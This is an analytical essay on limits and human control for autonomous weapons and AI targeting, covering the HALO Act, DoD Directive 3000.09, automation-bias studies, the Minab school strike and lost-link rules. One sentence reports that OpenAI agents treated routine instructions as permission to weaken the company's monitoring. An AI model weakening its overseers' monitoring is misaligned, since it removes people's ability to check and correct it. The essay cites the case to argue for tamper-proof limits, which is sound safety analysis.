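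The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would put similar limits into law and tighten them. Section 3 adds a "designated set of potential targets" to the limits on time and area. Each weapon would have to have constraints on its actions, targets, area, time and context, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". A commander would have to carry out an independent review before the weapon attacks targets that nobody had authorised, or before its target set or area grows materially.

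The two texts also differ on what happens when a weapon reaches its limits. If a drone is following a column of tanks and the column leaves the permitted area, the drone could continue under the directive after checking with its operator. Under the HALO Act, it would have to break off until both the operator and the commander had evaluated the problem.

The ban on a system widening its own limits is probably the bill's most useful addition. A written instruction may not be enough to enforce it, since OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. A more reliable design would store the limits in a separate component that the targeting software can read but not change, and the weapon would fire only if that component verified that the limits were met.

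The bill also has weaknesses. It defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general far from the battle, who would be poorly placed to review a change within minutes. Section 3 covers only weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, so it might not cover a weapon with simple fixed rules.

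Neither text sets numerical limits. Both let the commander decide the duration and area, and neither expressly caps the number of attacks. A commander who designated a whole province for a month could comply with the wording on time and area, although the law of war and other parts of both texts would still apply.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further. States would have to limit each weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use, including the number of engagements, and keep it away from civilians. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible. The treaty would ban weapons that target people. It would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, since a commander cannot set sensible limits for them.

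The HALO Act's rules on civilians are much more permissive. The Act would keep the directive's exemption from special review for supervised defensive weapons, unless their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon could tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings, but the Act would not ban its use there.

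The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* says the proposed rules are in line with current military practice. This is partly true, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator watching. But the ICRC's 2026 paper itself warns that armed forces are loosening these constraints, so current practice is becoming a weaker argument for the rules.

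States have written such limits into older treaties. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and can destroy itself.

Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. In 1996 states agreed on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay active. A year later, most states decided these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban those mines. Limits on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if armies treated fences and timers as optional during a war.

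### From national policy to mission settings

A limit passes through several hands before it reaches a weapon. The table follows an imaginary attack drone in an American-style system.

| Level | Who sets the limits | Example | Who may loosen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| National approval | Senior defence officials | Armoured vehicles in open country | The same officials, after a new review |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior headquarters, with legal advisers | Only east of the river, and never within 2 km of a town | The authority that issued the rules |
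| Mission order | The brigade commander | A box of 6 by 4 km, from 5 to 7 a.m. | The brigade commander, within the rules of engagement |
| Mission settings | The drone's operator | The same box and times, with at most two attacks | The operator, within the order |

People at each level may normally tighten the limits they receive, but they need permission from a higher level to loosen them. The operator could shorten the mission to one hour without asking anybody. Extending it to 8 a.m. would require the brigade commander's approval, and crossing the river would require a change in the rules of engagement. The drone should not be able to loosen any limit.

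Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially from those that officials approved. Adding ordinary trucks to its target list, for example, could require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The regional commanders who run American operations must also use weapons in ways consistent with how they were designed, tested and approved.

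Rules of engagement turn political aims into military orders. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* explains that these rules may be deployment orders, operational plans or standing directives, and that military lawyers usually write them. Drafters can start from templates such as the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* by Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009). Most soldiers never see the full rules, but they often get a memory card with a simplified version.

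An operator can enter coordinates, times and target profiles into a machine, but not "hostile intent" or "excessive civilian harm". Somebody has to translate those ideas into simpler limits, such as a smaller area or a shorter list of targets, and may get it wrong. Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the existing system can cope but may eventually need rules written for particular weapons instead of for their operators. Such rules seem sensible for autonomous weapons, because lawyers and engineers would then work on the translation before a battle.

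Changes to these limits must also reach weapons already in the air. If a headquarters forbids attacks around a new refugee camp at noon, a drone launched at 11 may still carry the old map. Short missions reduce this problem because each launch uses the latest orders. The HALO Act would require records of targeting data and operators' actions, which could help investigators find out who changed a limit.

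### Calculating the exposure

These limits can reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks, which is the number of non-target vehicles a weapon meets per hour, multiplied by the hours it operates and by the chance that it wrongly attacks each one.

Suppose a weapon meets 30 such vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks 0.5 percent of them. In two hours it meets 60 vehicles, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 60 × 0.005 = 0.3. In 24 hours it meets 720, and the expected number is 3.6.

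These figures are invented, and they assume that traffic is steady, the error rate is the same day and night, the weapon can attack repeatedly, and nobody intervenes. If the errors are also independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent, in two hours, and about 97 percent in 24 hours.

The next table changes one limit at a time.

| Change to the two-hour mission | Expected wrongful attacks |
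|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Extend it to 24 hours | 3.6 |
| Shorten it to 30 minutes | 0.075 |
| Draw the box to avoid the main road, so that the weapon meets 6 vehicles an hour | 0.06 |
| Use a narrower target profile, which cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent | 0.06 |
| Add trucks to the permitted targets, which raises the error rate to 5 percent | 3 |
| Close the roads to 90 percent of civilian traffic | 0.03 |
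| Allow only one attack | About 0.26 |

Combining limits multiplies their effects. A 30-minute mission that avoids the main road has an expected 0.015 wrongful attacks, a twentieth of the original figure. Using more drones raises the expected number. Ten drones that each meet 30 vehicles an hour would make an average of three wrongful attacks in two hours.

A cap of one attack makes little difference on the short mission because two or more mistaken attacks were already unlikely. On the 24-hour mission, it cuts the expected number of mistaken attacks from 3.6 to about 0.97. Both results assume that the weapon does not use its one attack on a genuine target first.

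Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, studied self-destroying munitions that search an area for targets. He multiplied the number of misleading objects per square kilometre by the chance that one of them fools the sensor to get the rate of false attacks per square kilometre. This rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. Jacques expected it to be much lower when searching for a Scud launcher in the desert than when searching for a command van around a highway intersection. A munition's good record in the desert is therefore weak evidence of how many mistakes it would make near a highway.

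### Moving targets, mixed traffic and deception

An area limit is harder to keep small when the target can move. If scouts see a tank that can travel at 30 km an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the area is four times as large. An area large enough to be certain to include the tank would soon include many other things too. Limiting the delay between the sighting and the attack, or getting a new sighting, is usually safer than continuing to enlarge the area.

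An average error rate is misleading when traffic is mixed. A sensor might identify cars almost perfectly but often mistake a tractor with a long trailer for a missile launcher. Its error rate would then rise at harvest time, when more tractors are on the road. The errors would also not be independent, because the weapon could make the same mistake each time the tractor passed. Jacques warned that munitions flying the same path in the same direction would probably make similar mistakes, and recommended varying their approach routes.

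Sometimes the only lawful choice is not to launch a weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack a type of military troop carrier. Activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The ICRC also considers ordinary trucks that soldiers have repurposed to be high-risk targets, since fleeing civilians may drive similar ones.

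Deception can make the calculation useless. An enemy who learned how the sensor worked might disguise tanks as trucks, or make civilian vehicles resemble tanks. If the error rate rose from 0.5 to 20 percent, the expected number of wrongful attacks in two hours would rise from 0.3 to 12. A cap on attacks limits the harm even when the estimated error rate is badly wrong. With a cap of two, the weapon could make at most two wrongful attacks. The enemy could still use up the cap with cheap decoys, but this would waste the attacker's ammunition and not necessarily kill civilians.

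### Whether tight limits make a weapon useless

Soldiers may reasonably object that a weapon under strict limits will miss its targets. Enemy vehicles may leave the permitted area, and a drone that turns back after 30 minutes may leave just before they appear. But mistakes also reduce military effectiveness, because a munition that destroys itself hitting a bus can no longer be used against a tank.

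Jacques modelled this effect for a single munition searching 50 square kilometres for one target. He assumed that the sensor recognises the target 80 percent of the time and that the warhead then destroys it 80 percent of the time. His formula gives about a 50 percent chance of success with one false attack per 100 square kilometres, falling to about 13 percent with one per 10 square kilometres. Avoiding places full of misleading objects can therefore help the attacker as well as civilians.

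A later model, in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005), measured the trade-off more directly. A mission planner set the highest acceptable chance of a false attack, meaning an attack on something other than the target, and the munition met this limit by requiring a closer match before it attacked. In the paper's example, the munition searched for one stationary target among an average of 25 misleading objects. Without a limit, the best setting gave a 53.5 percent chance of attacking the target and a 31.8 percent chance of a false attack. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20 percent reduced it by more than a third and lowered the chance of attacking the target by about a tenth, to 48.3 percent.

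Tighter caps on false attacks make a weapon less likely to attack its target. If the planner caps false attacks at 10 percent, the formulas of Kish and colleagues give only about a 32 percent chance of attacking the target. The model leaves out moving targets and enemy deception, and its sensor is hypothetical. It is still good evidence that moderate limits need not make a weapon ineffective, but it also shows that very strict limits can.

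The right limits also depend on the mission. In a US Army War College monograph on when, where and how to use lethal autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) considers three missions: attacking critical targets, protection, and denying terrain to an enemy. A gun that protects a ship can operate within a small area and fire only at fast incoming objects. A strike on a known missile launcher may need only minutes. Tight limits are much harder to apply to terrain denial, because its purpose is to threaten whatever enters an area for as long as possible.

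A commander could replace one 24-hour mission with twelve two-hour missions. If nothing else changed, the expected number of wrongful attacks would stay the same, since 12 × 0.3 is still 3.6. The benefit comes from the eleven breaks, when people can check what the weapon hit, move the box away from new traffic or cancel the next launch. There is little benefit if they use the breaks only to restart the timer.

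## Making human approval more than a formality

Breaks between missions help only if people use them to look for mistakes. Similarly, the approval that US commanders promise before every strike adds protection only if the approving officer could have noticed that the machine's proposal was wrong and stopped the attack. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

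### What a reviewer needs

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum decision time or standard of evidence for its "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it ordinarily does not cover Maven. One workable reading is that the level of judgment is appropriate if the person had a realistic chance of finding a serious error and the power to act on it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly lists training, information, time and procedures as what decision-makers need to apply the law of war.

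The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, because they believed a missile was flying at them. Officers planning an attack on a building rarely face such pressure unless their own side creates it. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force that chooses a fast AI method cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The argument seems right for planned strikes, but it is harder to apply to a mobile missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes.

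The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the software. Someone who sees only the software's summary can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. A recent satellite image or a public map of schools would let the reviewer verify it, provided the software did not use the same source. The reviewer needs training, too, to know when the software tends to fail, for example in bad weather or when records are old.

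Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse, at least until someone more senior has considered the objection, and must not be penalized for using it. Even a small penalty can discourage refusal. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a page of explanation, tired people will approve more. A commander who counts strikes as output will also see a refusal as lost output. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that armed forces currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

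### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an aid that deserves trust, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

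*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, which tested 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong.

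Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People were also more likely to change their answer in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points.

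Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often that reliance does harm.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to a group closer to the people who will do this work: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. For only the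 rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8 and 18 percent.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, so the study concludes that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of rounds suggests that it included people who were right from the start. Otherwise, if half the advice was correct, the figure would mean that people ignored correct advice about nine times in ten.

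The lower error rate among cadets is more convincing, and it held up after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better practice scores, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also volunteers on a university course who judged ten aircraft each, with no commander waiting for an answer.

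The test may make human approval look safer than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user normally starts from the machine's proposal. The test also could not measure whether people would notice something the machine had left out, such as a school missing from a database.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, although the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the label. Kahn and colleagues treat this response to the label as a sign of sound judgment, and outside a laboratory it would be. But it also means that an army that exaggerated how well it had tested a system could mislead even well-trained reviewers.

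More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 2,000 good proposals in a row may have stopped looking for mistakes by the time one appears.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not binding and does not say how much training is enough.

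### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

The best-known dispute about human review in practice concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Kahn and colleagues write that Israeli forces in Gaza used Lavender and another system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports alleged that officers had only seconds to review each Lavender recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, citing later Washington Post reporting. In their view, the important issue was how much confidence commanders required before treating someone as a target.

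That would not make the review of each name much more reassuring. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people, each with a 90 percent chance of being a combatant. About 100 are not combatants. If commanders accept a 70 percent chance, a list of the same length contains about 300 people who are not combatants. An officer with the same data as the software could study each file for an hour and still be unable to tell who those people are. The person who sets the threshold would then make the most important decision, perhaps weeks before any strike.

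These figures are invented, and nobody outside the Israeli forces can say with confidence how often Lavender was wrong. The evidence of problems with the data in general is better. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza, some based on AI, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school

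The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. AI is known to have helped. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that Maven identified which unit could best strike a target and drew up options for the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US side of the war, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

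How carefully those people reviewed each target is much less clear. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence, but gave no figures. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media in May that the process was moving so fast that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. They killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), though other counts differ slightly. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. A July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites reports that investigators submitted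 their findings in April. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

Most accounts agree that old data played a central part. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US investigators had reached this preliminary conclusion by March. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates without checking recent images, although the school had been visible online for years. An analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). Nobody acted on the warning, and reviewers continued to approve the school as a legitimate target.

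Accounts conflict on AI's role in the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably been on a target list the United States had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the base again in the last day or two before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the school's new walls and separate entrance. Nobody interviewed knew whether they had asked.

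Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed overreliance on AI, along with outdated images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

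Both versions could be true. Maven might have recommended the building because a human-made database listed it as military, and officers might have trusted the recommendation because it came from Maven. Only the Pentagon's unpublished findings are likely to show whether the officers would have checked more carefully without the software.

Even those findings may be incomplete. According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, an official boasted after American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that AI had helped to find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. An armed force cannot compare the error rates of its software and its analysts unless it records which proposals came from software.

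Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officers also use more public information and review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building that has become a school, a person has to correct the entry, or the mistake could reappear in the next target list.

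### How much time careful review takes

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 proposed targets in a day, about as many as the campaign struck on its first day. At 10 minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 staff hours. At 20 seconds each, they would take less than 6 hours, so one person could approve the whole list in a shift. The headquarters could then truthfully announce that a human had approved every target.

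The next table assumes that a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day. It also shows the workload for 5,000 targets, Maven's reported daily capacity.

| Time per target | Staff hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers | Staff hours for 5,000 targets | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 28 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 6 | 167 | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 28 | 833 | 139 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 167 | 5,000 | 834 |

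Careful review requires fairly few people. Reviewing each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month for ten minutes would have taken about 2,170 hours, or 72 hours a day. Twelve reviewers could have done it, and 73 could have spent an hour on every target. By comparison, more than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The real number would be higher, because reviewers would also have to examine proposals they then rejected. Few people have the necessary skills and security clearance, but a shortage of staff would be a poor excuse for 20-second reviews in a planned campaign. Armed forces may also be partly responsible for the shortage, since they value this software for saving labour. Kahn and colleagues cite a case in which 20 soldiers using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff had during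 the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those staff presumably did clerical work, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

Other armed forces are also trying to save time in this way. British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its backers described it as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

### Minimum times and caps

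The simplest rule that follows from the calculation is a minimum review time. At 10 minutes per target, a reviewer working six hours a day could handle at most 36 targets. If the software produced more than the team could review, the surplus would have to wait. Without this minimum, the time for each target shrinks whenever the software gets faster.

A single minimum review time would suit few targets. Two minutes might be plenty for a warship on the open sea, while a building in a town could need an hour and a fresh satellite image. Commanders would also need an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire. Someone outside the targeting team could check every use of the exception afterwards to stop it from becoming routine.

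A minimum time is also easy to evade, because a reviewer can open a file and wait without reading it. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab, which passed several reviews over several years. Those reviewers lacked a current picture of the site, or a way to make an earlier doubt count. A more useful rule for such cases would require a recent image and a check against public maps, and would suspend any target while an analyst's concern about it remained unresolved. Software could do part of this work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a proposal for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies.

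### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors. One reviewer would miss 10. A second, working independently, would catch 8 of those and leave 2. But if both consult the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second review adds little. The second reviewer should therefore use different sources and not see the first one's verdict.

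Adding a second reviewer takes more staff hours and also blocks more valid targets. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 percent of the 950 valid targets, one reviewer blocks 95 of them, while two who can each veto a target block about 180. Some of those could be missile launchers that go on to kill people. A third person could settle disagreements, which would restore many valid targets to the approved list but also let a few errors back in.

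Planted test cases would measure whether reviewers are paying attention. The headquarters would mix a few proposals it knows to be wrong into the real ones and count how many the reviewers caught. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags. A military version would need a reliable safeguard to prevent planted targets from ever being sent to a weapon.

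With 20 planted cases a day, a team would face 140 in a week. If it caught 126, its detection rate would be 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A commander could set a minimum rate and slow the pace of approvals whenever the team fell below it. Measuring one reviewer would take much longer, since a person who reviews 36 targets a day would see, on average, fewer than one planted case a day.

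Planted cases might also keep people alert, given Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids that are always accurate. But the planted cases have to resemble the mistakes that matter. A team could become very good at spotting a bus labelled as a tank and still approve an attack on a school that was listed as a barracks in every official record.

### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

Critics of human approval can argue that it protects the institution more than civilians. Senior officials choose the software, the number of staff and the pace of the campaign. An operator has a few seconds to accept a proposal that looks like the last hundred. When a strike goes wrong, the operator's name is on the approval, and officials can say a human made the decision. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final call at Minab, EconoTimes reported. He may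 well be right, but we would still know little about whether that person had any reason to doubt the target.

Some researchers place most of the responsibility on the user. Kahn and colleagues write that people often blame the software for what is more accurately human error, unless an armed force's procedures tell operators to follow recommendations uncritically. That exception may cover many cases, because deadlines can make uncritical approval unavoidable even if no procedure orders it. A Lawfare article on the Minab strike blames the Defense Department rather than AI, and cites a mistaken US strike in Afghanistan in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

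People who are able to check proposals do catch errors. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. At Minab, a human analyst apparently found the problem seven years before the strike. The analyst knew enough to question the target, but no procedure forced anyone to answer.

It is less clear that adding AI to human review has made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after AI was introduced, but this does not show that AI caused the rise, since the war may have changed in other ways. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decided. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't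 get them.

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have solved these problems. A moratorium would remove the pressure from thousands of machine-made proposals a day, but it would leave old errors in the databases that human analysts use and rule out software that might catch them.

The objection about blame is convincing for 20-second approvals, but much weaker when the reviewer has enough time, separate sources and real authority to refuse. It would help investigators tell these cases apart if the records for each strike showed what the software proposed, what the reviewer opened and for how long, and how many other targets were waiting. If the reviewer had 20 seconds and no recent image, investigators should turn to whoever set the pace.

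## Shutdown, lost communications and enemy takeover

If a reviewer approves the wrong target, someone may still be able to stop the weapon before it does harm. They have to notice the mistake in time, and their command has to reach the weapon even if an enemy is jamming its communications.

### How long it takes to stop a weapon

To stop a weapon, someone must notice a fault, decide to intervene and send a command, and the weapon must then carry it out. Attacks may continue until it does.

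Suppose an automatic gun starts firing at the wrong targets once every 5 seconds. The operator takes 15 seconds to notice and 10 to decide. The command takes 4 seconds to arrive, and the gun takes another 6 to stop. In those 35 seconds it fires 7 times, first at the start and last at 30 seconds.

Now suppose the gun can fire only four shots before an operator has to authorise more. It fires the fourth shot 15 seconds after the first, just as the operator notices the problem, and then stops firing, however long the other steps take.

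| Situation | Time to stop | Attacks with no limit | Attacks with a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 35 seconds | 7 | 4 |
| Better equipment saves 8 seconds | 27 seconds | 6 | 4 |
| The operator notices in 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 | 4 |
| The operator takes 2 minutes to notice | 140 seconds | 28 | 4 |
| The command never arrives | No end | Until the ammunition runs out | 4 |

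In this example, a stop command does better than the limit only if it takes effect within 15 seconds of the first shot. Even with the limit, ten such guns could make 40 wrongful attacks, and an operator who authorises four more shots out of habit removes most of the benefit. A gun defending a ship against 20 missiles can't stop after four shots, so its crew depends much more on being able to intervene quickly.

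Noticing the fault was the longest step in the example, and better displays could shorten it. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires "transparent feedback on system status". The HALO Act, now before the U.S. Senate, would also require timely information about the quality of the data behind the weapon's actions. A warning about poor radar data might have given the Patriot crews in 2003 a reason to doubt the false missile track.

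Neither the directive nor section 3 of the bill sets a maximum time for stopping a weapon. Both require clear procedures for switching off its functions, and the bill specifies that operators must be able to "disable all weapon system functions". That works for a gun on the ground, but a drone that loses every function in flight will fall on whatever is below. Operators therefore need separate commands for ending the current attack, preventing new ones and shutting the machine down.

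### Choosing a response to a lost link

A drone can lose its radio link because of a hill, a broken antenna or an enemy jammer. Nobody can then send it new orders, so commanders have to decide before launch what it will do.

| Response | Where it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A reusable drone with enough fuel | The drone may get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
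| Loiter until contact returns | A short interruption | The drone uses up fuel, and the enemy may shoot it down |
| Disarm and land | A flight near civilians or friendly troops | The enemy may recover the drone and study it |
| Self-destruct | A munition that cannot return | The explosion or debris may hurt people below |
| Continue against targets already chosen | The last seconds of an attack | Nobody can call off the attack if a bus arrives |

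Commanders can combine these responses. A drone might loiter over open country for three minutes, then disarm its warhead and fly home. If it ran short of fuel, it would destroy itself over a field.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a more selective approach in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A weapon that loses contact or gets poor sensor data would lose only the permissions that depended on whatever failed. It might no longer be allowed to attack, for example, but could still navigate, follow a target and relay data. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors confirmed them.

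One obvious objection is that an enemy who knew that losing contact restricts a weapon's permissions would jam constantly to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good argument against ignoring the loss of contact, but the safe zone would still exist. An army taking fire from that zone would have a strong reason to let its weapons attack anyway.

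Oktenli is most concerned about the moment when contact returns. If a weapon regains permission to attack after one good signal, an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to influence when it may fire. He recommends that weapons lose permissions immediately but regain them slowly. Thermostats use a similar method, called hysteresis. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that it does not keep switching. To regain permission, a weapon might need 30 seconds of good data and a new confirmation from its operator.

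An enemy can also exploit slow recovery. If a weapon must go 30 seconds without jamming before it can fire, a burst every 25 seconds could keep it from firing indefinitely. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He does not propose one delay for every weapon, since a loitering munition near civilians can wait much longer than a defence against a mass missile attack.

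### The rule against choosing new targets

The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, included a lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If such a weapon lost contact, it could attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an authorised operator had already selected. For example, a drone could finish its attack on a chosen tank but could not select another one to attack.

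The 2023 directive does not contain this rule. The change has a limited effect, because any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs senior review unless an exemption applies. A drone designed to pick its own targets whenever its link failed would have such a mode. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule.

Under the current directive, officials may approve a weapon that keeps choosing targets while out of contact with its operators, provided it stays within its limits on time and area. If it could not finish an attack within those limits, it would have to break off, because no operator could give it further input.

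The HALO Act would restore the 2012 rule, put it into law and extend it to autonomous weapons. However, its wording is ambiguous for a weapon like the Harpy. The bill bars an unmanned weapon that is out of contact from attacking "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected. This suggests that an operator could select a type of radar in advance and let the weapon search for it without a communications link. But the same sentence bars attacks on individual targets that nobody selected, and a radar that switches on after launch would seem to be one.

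The strict reading would rule out most autonomous hunting for targets beyond radio range. The looser reading would still allow a commander to send a drone to attack any tank of a given model, so the rule would have much less effect. Congress should decide which reading it intends before passing the bill.

### Jamming and final guidance in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and jamming makes thousands of them crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which summarises a Reuters report. Both armies have responded with software that can finish an attack after the link fails. Usually the pilot picks a target on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

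Breaking Defense (March 2025) reported that this final approach covered the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 km an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. The report drew on research by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software that is easier to spread because companies can install it on many kinds of drone.

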